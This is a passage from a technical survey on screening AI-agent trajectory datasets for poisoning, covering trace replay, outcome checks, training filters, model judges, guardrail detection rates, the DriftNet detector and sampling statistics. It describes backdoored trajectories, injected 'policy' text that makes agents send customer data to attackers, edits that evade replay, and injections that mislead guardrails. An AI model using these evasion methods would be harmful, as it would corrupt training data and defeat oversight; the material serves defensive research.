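A trace often lacks the evidence needed to tell whether an unfamiliar action was right. The natural check is to replay the trajectory, that is, run its recorded actions again and see whether they produce the same observations and result. This only works if the environment has changed little since the run, but live pages change, accounts and logins expire, and tool operators release new versions. Some actions, such as payments and emails, are unsafe to repeat. Replaying a poisoned trajectory could even carry out its payload, so a reviewer should block outgoing connections or redirect them to a dummy server.

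The agent's closing message is a poor substitute for replay. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines runs in which an agent says it completed a task but the environment's state shows that it failed. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-Bench, such runs made up 3% of failures in the telecom tasks but 45–48% in domains where only the agent can act. For high-stakes uses, the study recommends checking trajectories directly against the environment.

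### How quickly live websites change

Mind2Web is a collection of human web demonstrations from 2023. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) drew 650 of its tasks at random and found that, after about two years, 47% were either invalid or had outdated reference trajectories. They built a replacement called Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on live sites, and promised to keep it current.

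Other sets of live tasks have shrunk too. *Back to Basics* (2026) uses 536 of the 643 tasks in WebVoyager, an older benchmark, after removing outdated tasks and those no agent could complete from the researchers' network. The researchers also had to move travel dates forward by three years in 64 of the tasks. *WebFovea* (2026) reports on 100 public tasks from another live benchmark. In 13 of them, the reference answer no longer matched the site or relied on a different definition, and 16 sites were unreachable.

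These counts depend partly on the tester's network and judgment. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) points out that one team excluded 55 WebVoyager tasks as impossible, although many were difficult but possible.

Changes can also show up within weeks. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a judge repeatedly checked the claims in a set of agent runs against the live pages the agent had cited. The average score was 68.98% at first, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. The runs were the same each time, so the web must have changed.

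The closest measurement to a reviewer's replay comes from Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*. They repeated the tool calls from 246 recorded trajectories on live servers of the kind that Toucan used. Of the 938 calls that completed, only 33% returned exactly the recorded result. Almost all the others still worked but returned something different, and 0.4% broke for an identifiable reason, such as a changed interface. Another 320 calls failed without a clear cause. If all of those failures were permanent, the breakage rate would be 26%.

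The match rate was 90% for developer tools, whose content people rarely rewrite, but 19% for science and health sources. Kamiński and colleagues never repeated calls to servers that can change data, and they skipped 40 calls because login details or files were missing.

A task can still be possible long after its pages have changed. A replay compares outputs, so the 33% figure is a better guide to what a reviewer will find than the number of tasks that still work.

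### Levels of replay

How much a replay can establish depends on how much of the environment someone preserved.

| Preserved environment | What a reviewer can verify | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Software task packaged with its files and tests | Whether the commands give the recorded outputs and the tests pass | Steps that used the internet, and anything the tests ignore |
| Self-hosted website with a reset function | Whether pages and database changes match, including orders and posts | Whether the real site would behave the same way |
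| Archived pages | Whether a page contained the recorded text | Interactions that nobody recorded |
| None, because the site is live | What the page contains now | What it contained during the run |

Packaged software tasks are the easiest to replay. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks that come with instructions, input files, tests and a Docker container, an isolated copy of the software an agent needs. A reviewer can start the container, run the recorded commands and compare the output. The output may still not match exactly, because agents can install packages as they work and a replay might download newer versions. Nearly half of the paper's trajectories come from math and coding problems that were converted from other datasets and have no tests.

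Reviewers can also reset self-hosted websites to a known state. *WebArena* (2023) describes standalone sites that avoid the CAPTCHAs, content updates and configuration changes that make live sites hard to compare over time. A reviewer can safely repeat a purchase on one of these sites, but someone has to build each site. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) automated much of this work and reconstructed 244 websites from real addresses. These reconstructions help with checking new trajectories collected on them, but are less useful for checking an old recording from the original site, because they may differ from what the agent encountered.

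Web archives preserve real pages more faithfully. *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) used files that store a page's code, images and network responses. If the archive has everything the page needs, the page appears exactly as it did originally, and nothing a reviewer does there affects the real site. A click that requires something the archive lacks produces an error. Sites that block bots often can't be archived, and addresses that contain timestamps or session numbers need special handling.

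Tool outputs can be archived too. Kamiński and colleagues score agents in a simulated world that returns the recorded result when a call is close enough to a recorded one, and an error otherwise. This gives every agent the same conditions, but it doesn't show that the recordings are authentic. If a reviewer's copy of the environment is built from the trajectories under review, a forged tool output will match its own recording perfectly.

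A reviewer can only compare a recording from a live site with the site as it is now. *TimeWarp* (2026) argues that uncontrolled updates will always limit how reproducible live-web results are, and that bot defenses will probably become stricter. *WebFovea* suggests storing a timestamped screenshot with each reference answer. Developers who collect trajectories could store one with each recorded page.

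### Edited traces and faithful recordings

Replay is most useful for detecting changes made to a trace after the agent had finished. In the poisoned retail trajectory, the attacker added a privacy notice to the end of a customer record. A reviewer could run the same lookup in a clean copy of the τ-Bench shop and get the record without the notice. The mismatch would be strong evidence of editing, because the environment never produced the recorded observation.

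The reviewer has to get the clean copy from someone other than the dataset's supplier, because a dishonest supplier who also provides the container or the archive can put the same notice in it.

An edit that changes only the actions is harder to expose. Mohammadi (2026) made test data this way in *trajectory-judge*. A program changed one step in a correct customer-service run, then executed the edited list of calls in a fresh copy of the environment, so every observation in the result is genuine. An attacker with access to the environment could do the same and produce a trajectory that replays correctly, as long as the trigger was something that already occurred there, such as a common phrase.

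In environment poisoning, a planted page misleads the teacher, and the trajectory accurately records what the teacher did. If the page is still there during replay, repeating the actions produces the same page and the same data transfer. This match shows that the recording is accurate, but not that the trajectory is safe to train on.

If the attacker has since removed the planted text, the replay will differ from the recording, but so will replays of many clean pages. An independent archive from the week of the recording might contain the text. The reviewer could then confirm that the trace is authentic, but would still have to recognize the text as an attack.

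A related check is to give the teacher model the recorded history up to a suspicious step and have it choose the next action several times. If an attacker edited the payload into the trace, the teacher should rarely or never choose it. If an injection misled the teacher, it will probably choose the payload again, which suggests that something in the preceding text causes it. This check requires the same model version and the original instructions, and published datasets often lack one or both.

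Ordinary randomness creates false alarms even in a well-preserved environment. Order numbers, timestamps and the sequence of search results can change between runs. If each call independently had a 90% chance of matching, as with the developer tools, a clean trajectory with ten calls would match completely only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

Repeating recorded calls causes more false alarms on live servers, where results change over time. Suppose a reviewer repeats one call from each of 4,000 clean trajectories and 100 poisoned ones, and flags every trajectory whose result differs from the recorded one. If two thirds of the clean calls return a different result, the reviewer flags about 2,670 clean trajectories. Even if the reviewer also flags all 100 poisoned ones, they make up less than 4% of the flagged trajectories.

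The reviewer can cause mismatches too. In an early run, Kamiński and colleagues lost nine of ten Wikipedia traces because their own simultaneous requests exceeded the site's limits.

Looking at what changed is more useful than counting every difference, since some differences, such as a new price or timestamp, are expected. An extra sentence in one customer record deserves a closer look if nothing like it appears in the tool's other outputs.

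### Why outcome checks don't settle the matter

Outcome checks miss a harmful extra step if the agent still completes the task, as happened when the backdoor survived reinforcement learning. For example, τ-Bench compares the final state of a shop's database with the expected state. This comparison would miss an agent sending a customer's details to an outside server, because doing so doesn't change the database.

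More detailed checks can have the same weakness. Kamiński and colleagues check that certain effects occurred during a run, such as a call to a suitable tool or the appearance of a required value. They tolerate extra calls because agents can reach the same result by different routes. A task can also list forbidden effects, such as deleting the wrong record, and an agent fails if it causes one. An agent that transferred data would fail only if the task's designer had thought to forbid the transfer.

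Mohammadi measured how much a judge misses when it receives only the user's request and the agent's final reply. The test used a simulated support desk with a written refund procedure. For instance, the agent should confirm that a customer is eligible before issuing a refund, but the refund tool works even if the agent skips this check. The test included 100 clean runs and 300 copies, each with a single fault. In 200 of the faulty copies, the final reply was identical to the clean run's.

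The judge, a language model with 14 billion parameters, flagged between 34% and 76% of those 200 runs, depending on the type of fault. That looks like partial success until one compares each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching clean runs flagged

The result was zero. The judge had the same text in both cases and gave the same verdict, so its apparent detections were only false alarms, occurring at their usual rate.

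When the same model was shown every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones. This is encouraging, but the runs were short and scripted, the model had a written procedure to compare them with, and none of the faults was a disguised data transfer. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter model flagged every clean run under the same instructions, so giving a judge the full trace is not enough.

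### What published filters test

Most developers filter trajectories before training, and the filters may also remove some poisoned demonstrations. The published criteria for four recent pipelines are detailed enough to consider how each would treat an otherwise successful trajectory with one unneeded data transfer.

Pi and colleagues removed tasks that overlapped with their benchmark, and responses that revealed the model's identity or contained Chinese characters. They also tried keeping only trajectories that the teacher had completed, or only those that passed the tests. An 8-billion-parameter student scored 12.4% on a benchmark of terminal tasks after training on all the synthetic-task data, 6.74% after training on only the completed trajectories, and 5.06% after training on only the successful ones. They therefore kept the unsuccessful trajectories. The filtered sets were less than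 half the size of the full one, which may explain much of the difference in scores.

Keeping only successful trajectories would not have removed poisoned ones that still completed the task, and it could have increased their share of the data. The filter kept about 32% of the synthetic-task data, so if 1% of the original trajectories had been poisoned and all of those had passed, they would have made up about 3% of what remained.

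*SKT* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected trajectories of agents using "skills", which are packages of instructions for particular kinds of work. Under its fixed rules, an attempt must get full marks from the task's evaluator, end normally, contain well-formed tool calls and show that the agent opened every required skill. A language model then checks that each skill guided a real decision and that the agent applied it correctly. If an attempt fails, the teacher starts again. This produced 27,164 trajectories from 32,000 combinations of task, teacher and agent software. None of the criteria tests whether the agent did anything beyond what they require.

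Tan and colleagues found that training on unverified data lowered a student's scores on all four of their benchmarks, whereas Pi and colleagues got their best result without filtering. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the unverified data in *SKT* also came from unchecked tasks. Both groups chose filters based on the student's performance, without considering security.

A stricter test of usefulness appears in Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *OpenVisTool*, which covers agents that use tools to examine images. After removing traces with failed tools or missing observations, the researchers require a correct answer. They then give the recorded tool calls and results to a smaller model, called the probe, and keep the trajectory only if

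p(with tool results) − p(without them) ≥ 0.25

where p is the share of four attempts that the probe answers correctly. One additional correct answer is enough. The test treats all the calls in a trace as a unit, so a data transfer would pass alongside calls that helped. A developer could instead leave out one call at a time. The transfer would then turn out to contribute nothing, but so would many honest calls, such as searches that led nowhere.

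The filter in *VideoResearchAgent* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a suitable criterion. It uses a language model to judge the trajectories of an agent that answers questions by finding and watching online videos. The judge's instructions warn against tool calls whose results the agent never uses, a description that would fit many data transfers. But the rule is to discard a trajectory when redundant or aimless calls dominate it. The 2,301 trajectories that were kept average more than eight tool calls each, so one stray call would probably not get a trajectory discarded. The judge also receives a placeholder instead of each video frame, so it couldn't detect a trigger in the picture.

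| Pipeline | Main criteria | Would one unneeded transfer fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Pi and colleagues | No benchmark overlap, identity leaks or Chinese characters | No |
| Tan and colleagues | Full marks, normal ending, proper use of every required skill | No |
| Xiang and colleagues | Correct answer, and tool results that help another model | Not if the other calls help |
| Zhou and colleagues | Coherent progress, useful calls, an answer based on evidence | Possibly, but one call is unlikely to decide the verdict |

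A crude payload could still fail for other reasons. For example, if the outside server didn't respond, a rule against failed tool calls might remove the trajectory. An attacker can avoid this by making the server return an ordinary confirmation.

### How often model judges accept failed runs

Many web tasks have no tests, so developers rely on language models to decide which runs succeeded. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) checked how reliable these decisions are. The researchers collected 1,302 runs by four web agents on five benchmarks and had six experts label the runs for success, side effects and pointless repetition. On runs that two experts labeled, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

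The main measure was precision, the share of accepted runs that the experts also considered successful. The best of 12 model judges reached 69.8%, so about 30% of the runs it accepted had failed. A version of the judge used in NNetNav reached 52.5%. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks reached 83.8% but accepted only 55.9% of the successful runs.

Newer judges make fewer of these mistakes but reject more good runs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports results on 292 runs from the same collection. The judges that write out an assessment had a precision of 77–89% but accepted only 35–65% of the successful runs. Kev-4B, a model designed to make quick decisions, accepted 88.0% of the successful runs with a precision of 65.3%. The sample was smaller and excluded some benchmarks, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the older ones.

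A strong teacher's failures may be especially hard to recognize. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) finds that judges were more likely to accept a failed run if it came from a more capable agent. They also accepted 12.4% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved, compared with 23–26% on tasks that at least one other agent had. The collection covers only four agents, which is few for a general claim about capability, but the pattern would matter if it holds, because developers usually choose the strongest teacher they can afford.

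The experts' labels also contain mistakes. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), another expert rechecked 30 of the runs that the experts had labeled successful and judged that 8 had failed. In one of those 8, the task was to find a screenshot of a desktop computer, but the agent chose a screenshot from a phone. The paper's automated judges also agreed with people less about an agent's process than about the outcome.

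For poisoning, the label for side effects matters more than the label for success. Lù and colleagues asked whether the agent took unnecessary actions that could have unintended consequences, such as buying products the user hadn't requested. An unneeded data transfer would also count. They tested GPT-4o mini on this question with four combinations of page text and screenshots, and its precision never exceeded 7.2%. At that rate, a reviewer would read about 13 false alarms for every run with a real side effect, and the judge would still miss nearly a quarter of the real ones at best.

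## Screening every trajectory with automated detectors

A classifier can process all of a large trajectory dataset, which nobody could read in full. The most readily available classifiers are guardrail models, which flag harmful text or actions. Developers mostly use them to monitor deployed chatbots and agents, but can also run them on a dataset before training.

### How guardrail screening works

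A guardrail model reads an example, or one turn of it, and returns a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". The developer then deletes the flagged examples or has a person check them. To measure how well this works, researchers need a dataset in which they already know what is poisoned, so they usually poison one themselves. They can then calculate two rates:

detection rate (d) = poisoned examples flagged / all poisoned examples

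false-positive rate (f) = clean examples flagged / all clean examples

A reviewer also wants to know how many of the flags will be right. That depends on how rare the poison is. With P poisoned examples and C clean ones,

share of flags that are right = dP / (dP + fC)

If a detector flagged examples at random, d and f would be equal, and the flagged examples would contain the same share of poison as the whole dataset. A useful detector needs d to be well above f, and the rarer the poison, the bigger the gap has to be.

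### Four guardrail models on poisoned trajectories

Boisvert and colleagues ran four off-the-shelf guardrail models on the datasets they had poisoned. Each cell below gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate, in percent. The web examples are single steps and the tool examples are whole trajectories.

| Guardrail model | Edited web data | Edited tool data | Web data from poisoned pages | Tool data from a poisoned tool |
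|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 0.11 / 0.06 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.19 / 0.62 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 69.3 / 0.0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 7.46 / 9.32 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

Every model caught less than 8% of the poison that the researchers had edited directly into the data. GPT-OSS-Safeguard had the highest detection rate on the edited web data, 7.46%, but it flagged clean steps more often than poisoned ones. All four models did the same on the edited tool data.

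AprielGuard did much better on web data from poisoned pages, catching 69.3% of the poisoned steps with no false positives. These steps contain the injected text that misled the teacher model, and that text is far more conspicuous than a privacy notice. But AprielGuard caught only 9.7% of the poisoned steps in the tool data from the poisoned tool, even though that data also contains injected text.

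### False alarms and leftover poison

Suppose a developer uses GPT-OSS-Safeguard to screen the web dataset with 454 poisoned steps and about 45,000 clean ones, the mixture that produced a 99.1% attack success rate. The expected flags are:

- poisoned steps: 454 × 0.0746 ≈ 34
- clean steps: 45,000 × 0.0932 ≈ 4,200

A reviewer would have to read about 125 flagged steps to find each poisoned one, compared with about 100 steps picked at random. If the developer deleted every flagged step, 420 poisoned steps and about 40,800 clean ones would remain, raising the poisoned share from 1.00% to 1.02%.

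AprielGuard would flag about 14 poisoned steps and 280 clean ones. About one flag in 20 would be right, which is better than reading steps at random, but 440 poisoned steps would remain. Running all four models would not help much. Even if no two caught the same step, they would find at most 53 of the 454 poisoned steps. About 400 would remain, well above the 225 that were enough for the attack to work at least occasionally.

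The detection rate a developer needs depends on how much poison the attacker planted and how much can safely remain:

required detection rate = 1 − (amount that can remain / amount planted)

In the tool-use tests, 40 poisoned trajectories among 4,000 had no effect. The developer doesn't know how many trajectories the attacker planted, so they don't know what detection rate would reduce the number to 40. A detector would have to catch 60% of the poisoned trajectories if the attacker planted 100, 80% if they planted 200, and 90% if they planted 400.

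The web data from poisoned pages is a closer case. AprielGuard would leave 30.7% of the 1,242 poisoned steps, or about 380. Boisvert and colleagues report 372, but the difference doesn't matter because both numbers lie between the 225 steps that gave an attack success rate above zero and the 454 that gave 99.1%. They consider the remaining steps more than enough to compromise the model. That is likely but untested, because they measured those thresholds with a different trigger and don't report training a student model on the filtered data.

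A reviewer might also do better than this arithmetic suggests. AprielGuard would flag about 860 poisoned steps and no clean ones, and every poisoned step in this experiment contains the same injected text. Anyone who read a few of the flagged steps before deleting them would recognize an attack and could search the dataset for that text to find the rest. The search would be harder if the attacker varied the wording from page to page.

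Boisvert and colleagues calculate that 158 of the 200 poisoned trajectories in the data from the poisoned tool would survive GPT-OSS-Safeguard, more than the 100 that made the attack reliable. They counted a trajectory as caught only if the model flagged the correct turn, but it often flagged an earlier one, such as a message in which the customer gives a card number. A developer who deleted every trajectory with a flag would remove those too. If the model flags poisoned trajectories about as often as clean ones, roughly 100 of the 200 would remain, and the developer would also have deleted half of the clean data.

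### Why the guardrails failed

Boisvert and colleagues blame the failures mainly on the guardrails analyzing inputs and outputs in isolation. Guardrails that work this way can't detect the theft in the poisoned retail trajectory, because recognizing it requires knowing both the shop's policy and the customer's request.

Personal data caused most of the false alarms from GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Customer service tasks in τ-Bench involve names, addresses and payment cards, and the model flagged these whether or not anyone misused them. Exempting personal data from the screening might hide the payload, which also consists of personal data.

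Text inside the trajectory may also mislead the guardrail. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught 0.11% and 0.99% of the edited web steps but none of the steps from the poisoned pages, even though the latter contain far more suspicious text. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that the injection in effect jailbreaks the guardrails too. The evidence for this is thin, because the two detection rates were already close to zero on the edited steps and AprielGuard's rate rose sharply on the same data. Still, a guardrail that is itself a language model can follow instructions in the text it is checking, so developers can't safely assume that it will ignore them.

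Length is another likely problem. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) note that developers train and test guardrails almost entirely on short text. Based on their experiments, they attribute failures on long inputs to dilution, meaning that the unsafe passage is too small a share of the input, rather than to length itself. Checking the input in chunks, one of their remedies, improved the average result of six guardrails by 22%. But in a trajectory, a chunk small enough to make an injected passage stand out may not include the policy or request that would show a tool call to be improper. A developer could check chunks for injected text and the whole trajectory for unjustified actions.

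Guardrails that monitor the finished agent did little to stop it from acting on poison that screening had missed. Boisvert and colleagues tested Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall, a package of security filters, each set to stop a task whenever it detected something malicious. The web student trained on data from poisoned pages carried out the payload in 91.65% of runs without a guardrail, 84.55% with LlamaFirewall and 92.73% with Granite Guardian. The tool-use student's rate stayed at 100% with either guardrail.

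### AgentDrift

A detector that reads the whole trajectory should avoid some of these failures, but training one takes many labeled examples. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, provide 12,536 synthetic trajectories of agents handling email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote them all, and each of the 71,024 steps has one of four labels:

- benign, if the step serves the user's task;
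- injection point, if it contains an injected instruction that the agent later follows;
- hijacked, if the action serves the attacker;
- failed injection, if it contains an injected instruction that the agent refuses.

In one example, a customer asks about a loan and its fees. The fee lookup returns the fees along with a fake policy about a security review. The agent follows the policy and adds the attacker's address to the customer's account as a payee. It uses a normal banking tool to do this, and the only clue in the action itself is that the address is outside the bank's domain.

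The attacks follow three patterns. In a full hijack, every step after the injection serves the attacker. In a partial hijack, the agent obeys for one or two steps, then notices and recovers. In delayed execution, the agent continues its task, takes one harmful step later and then resumes. The poisoned retail trajectory is closest to the last two, since the agent makes one bad call and returns to its task.

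The corpus also has 1,500 trajectories in which the agent resists an injection and 1,500 "hard negatives", in which legitimate content looks suspicious. One example is a request to forward a report to the company's own audit address. Both sets are useful for testing a dataset screener because neither teaches an agent to misbehave, and deleting them would remove good examples of how to handle injections and suspicious-looking content.

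Keyword searches also work badly. Pinjari and Saint-Germain compiled 26 suspicious terms, such as "audit" and "transfer". At least one appears in 97.3% of the hard negatives and 94.7% of the resisted attacks, but in only 71.0% of the successful attacks. About one successful attack in five contains none of these terms and no outside address or link in the agent's actions.

### DriftNet

In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small detector on this corpus. The detector first converts each step into 772 numbers. A ready-made sentence encoder produces 768 of them from the step's text, giving similar passages similar numbers. The other four describe the email addresses and links in the agent's action, including whether they are outside the user's known contacts and organizations.

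A transformer, the kind of network that language models use, then relates each step to all the others and produces a new set of numbers, h1 to hT, for the T steps. Two small classifiers use the result:

probability that the trajectory is compromised = σ(g(average of h1, ..., hT))

label of step t = the most probable of the four labels, given ht

Here g is a small trained network, and σ converts its output to a probability between 0 and 1. The part that needs training has fewer than 2 million parameters, compared with 8 billion or more for typical guardrails. Each pass through the training data takes minutes on a single GPU. Scoring a trajectory takes one run of the network, so screening even a very large dataset would take little compute.

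The test used 1,722 trajectories whose tasks did not appear in training. The table compares DriftNet with a simple statistical model that counts steps, outside addresses and links, certain tool calls and suspicious keywords.

| Kind of trajectory | Number | Flagged by the simple model | Flagged by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijack | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
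| Delayed execution | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |
| Ordinary benign | 525 | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Resisted attack | 218 | 17.0% | 0% |
| Hard negative | 204 | 8.3% | 2.9% |

Overall, DriftNet caught 98.5% of the attacks. It also identified the exact step where the injection entered in 98.7% of the attacked trajectories, so a reviewer would know where to start reading.

If these rates held for a dataset with 100 poisoned trajectories and 4,000 clean ones, DriftNet would flag about 98 poisoned and 60 clean trajectories, and the two poisoned ones it missed would be harmless. For the 107,185 coding trajectories in Orchard-SWE, a 1.5% false-positive rate would mean about 1,600 false alarms. One person would need about a year to read those in full, compared with 66 years for the whole dataset.

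### Whether DriftNet's results would carry over

Detectors will probably score lower on real data, partly because the test data came from the same generator as the training data, and a detector can learn patterns specific to that generator. Nearly 29% of the injected passages in AgentDrift name an address at the same made-up domain. In four of the five subject areas, most of the invented users appear in only one kind of trajectory. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that a program that only looked up the user could tell attacked trajectories from the rest with 86.1% accuracy.

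DriftNet probably did not depend heavily on that second shortcut. In the email trajectories, where every kind of trajectory shares the same users, the lookup was right only 47.7% of the time, but DriftNet still caught 98.7% of attacks and flagged 0.5% of the rest. It may still have relied on other patterns in the generator's output. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that they have no results on other generators, on real agent traffic or against an attacker who knows about the detector.

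The trajectories are also much shorter than those in Orchard-SWE, with 3 to 11 steps and about 170 words on average. DriftNet represents each step's text with 768 numbers regardless of its length, so one planted sentence in a long web page or log would probably change those numbers very little.

A more basic difference from AgentDrift's attacks is that hidden poison doesn't need to contain an instruction. Those attacks are prompt injections, so the trajectory usually contains the instruction that the agent obeyed, but someone who edits a dataset directly needs only a harmless-looking trigger followed by the payload. Pinjari and Saint-Germain read all 12 attacks that DriftNet missed and found that 9 of the supposed injections contained no readable instruction. They attribute this to flaws in the synthetic data and argue that no detector could find an attack that isn't in the text. That is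 reasonable for their purpose, but a directly poisoned trajectory also lacks a readable instruction. It is unclear how many such attacks DriftNet caught, so the misses suggest that it could overlook direct poisoning but don't establish how often.

The features that track outside addresses could still expose a data transfer, since they depend on what the agent did rather than what it read. But in 11 of the 12 misses, the harmful actions, such as freezing a card or moving an email, stayed inside the user's own systems, so there was no outside address to detect. Using these features on another dataset requires a list of the user's contacts and organizations, which published trajectories rarely include. The features are also less informative for web browsing, as is a list of outbound addresses, and DriftNet's highest false-positive rate, 3.9%, was on web tasks.

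### Rules first, then a language model

A general language model needs no labeled training data and can follow an argument across many steps, but running one on every action is expensive. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, reduce the cost by using simple rules to choose which actions the model checks. Some rules look at a single action, such as a shell command that matches a certain pattern. Others look for a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and later sending something out. When a rule fires, Claude Sonnet 5.5 receives the task, the reason for the alert and the agent's recent history, and judges the action benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run.

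The same model also improves the rules and its own instructions by studying earlier mistakes. The system keeps a revision only if it raises

J = detection rate − false-positive rate − 0.1 × (cost / starting cost)

where cost is the average number of tokens used per run. Five rounds of revision raised detection on the tuning data from 47.5% to 95.0%.

The final test used 149 recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks. Of these, 81 were unsafe because the user asked for something harmful or the agent was careless.

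| Method | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checks every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| Original rules choose actions | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
| Revised rules choose actions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

The revised system uses 69% fewer tokens than checking everything, but it misses more unsafe runs. At these rates, screening 4,000 tool-use trajectories would take about 58 million tokens and produce about 240 false alarms. It would miss 27 of 100 poisoned trajectories, or 54 of 200. Both numbers are below the 80 that produced almost no attack success in the tool-use tests, so a detector can miss about a quarter of the poisoned trajectories and still stop a small attack.

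These rates are uncertain, however. The 5.9% false-positive rate comes from only 68 safe runs, four of which were flagged. On another set of 74 runs that Zhang and colleagues used for validation, the rate was 24.2%.

Some of the detections were also accidental, because Anthropic's safety filters sometimes blocked the model from processing a trace, and Zhang and colleagues counted each of these refusals as a detection. Of the revised system's 59 detections, 14 depended on a refusal. Without them, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. In one case, the filters blocked a task that asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", and removing that word ended the refusal. The filters therefore react to obvious signs of harm, which a careful attacker would leave out.

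The system is designed to stop a live agent, and two of its design choices don't suit a downloaded dataset. It assumes that nobody has altered the trace, but an attacker may have edited the file. To save tokens, it also shortens ordinary tool outputs before the model reads them, which could remove a trigger. The payload would remain, because the system keeps the agent's own actions in full.

The rules can also fail. Of the ten unsafe runs that only the full audit caught, five were missed because no rule selected the decisive action. Two of those actions were browser clicks that the trace recorded by element number, so no rule could match on what the agent had clicked. Many web datasets record clicks the same way.

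Zhang and colleagues also ran two simulations, in which agents gave up a secret key or destroyed a data store. The system caught all 20 attacks and raised no false alarms in 20 benign runs. Those harms are much more obvious than an unneeded data transfer in a customer service session.

### Frontier models as dataset screeners

No 2026 study appears to have measured how well a frontier model finds poisoned demonstrations in a trajectory dataset. Boisvert and colleagues list a GPT-5 judge among their defenses against an already backdoored model but report no score for it. Their printed instructions for the judge on tool-use tasks mention jailbreaks, harmful instructions and insecure code, but not data leaks.

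*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) is the closest test on agent data. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to remove the adversarial actions from a set of tool-use trajectories, trained Llama 3.3 70B on what was left, and checked it for misaligned behavior. They concluded that the filtering was not enough. However, the experiment tested what a model learns from filtered data, not how many poisoned examples a screener would find.

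A clearer measurement comes from chat data. Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini read 1,000 examples, list any suspicious themes and remove every example in the dataset that matched them. This caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor attack with a conspicuous trigger word, with 6.0% false positives. Against their own attack, in which each example looks harmless, it caught at most 1.2%. Giving the model a full description of the attack and its target raised the best result only to 5.8%, and the student models trained on the filtered data still acquired the hidden bias.

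The poisoned trajectories in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments fall somewhere between these extremes, and a capable model that knew the shop's policy could plausibly find the payload. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* gives some reason for caution. It describes poisoned training pairs that resemble ordinary ones and contain nothing overtly harmful. Three anomaly detectors and a language model judge screened these pairs. The best of the four, an anomaly detector, missed most of the poison and had an F1 score of only 0.378.

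A model can also flag too many harmless trajectories. After generating AgentDrift, Pinjari and Saint-Germain had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct review every trajectory for quality. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, often misclassifying legitimate requests as attacks. A manual check of 1,200 trajectories, including 200 hard negatives, found that the model was wrong and 99.6% of the labels were right. Stronger models would probably do better, but a screener that made the same mistake on real business data would flag so many legitimate trajectories that its alarms would be useless.

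*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) lets a language model inspect the dataset, question the student before and after fine-tuning, and then rate how risky the training job was. This may reveal poison that nobody could see in the data, but only after the developer has paid for the training. If the backdoor responds to one particular trigger, the auditing model must find that trigger before the student's answers can reveal the backdoor.

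A developer can test a screener on the dataset they are vetting by adding their own poisoned trajectories to a copy and counting how many the screener flags. Deleting the copy afterwards keeps the planted trajectories out of training. The result applies only to the kinds of poison the developer thought to add, but unlike published detection rates, it reflects the length, format and subject matter of the trajectories in that dataset.

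## What reviewing a random sample can and cannot show

Automated detectors miss too much to settle whether a dataset is safe, so most reviewers will also read part of it themselves. The simplest fair way to choose that part is at random. Inspectors of plants and livestock also look for something rare in quantities too large to check completely, and their statistics apply to training data with few changes.

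### The chance of finding one poisoned example

Let p be the poison rate, d the probability that the reviewer recognizes a poisoned example when they read it, and n the number of examples they read. One randomly chosen reading exposes poison with probability pd and fails to with probability 1 − pd. All n readings fail with probability (1 − pd)^n, so

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − pd)^n

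The examples can be steps or whole trajectories, as long as p and n count the same thing.

The International Plant Protection Convention sets rules for inspecting plant shipments for pests. Its *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016) uses the same product, pd, to calculate how many units to inspect. It advises against assuming that d is 100%, because some pests are hard to see and inspectors make mistakes.

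*Assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2017* includes a calculation of this kind for a tapeworm survey. One country wanted a 95% chance of detecting the parasite if 1% of a population of 380,000 animals had it. With a test that recognizes 78% of infections, it needed 383 samples. Formulas with and without the population size gave the same answer because 383 is a small part of 380,000.

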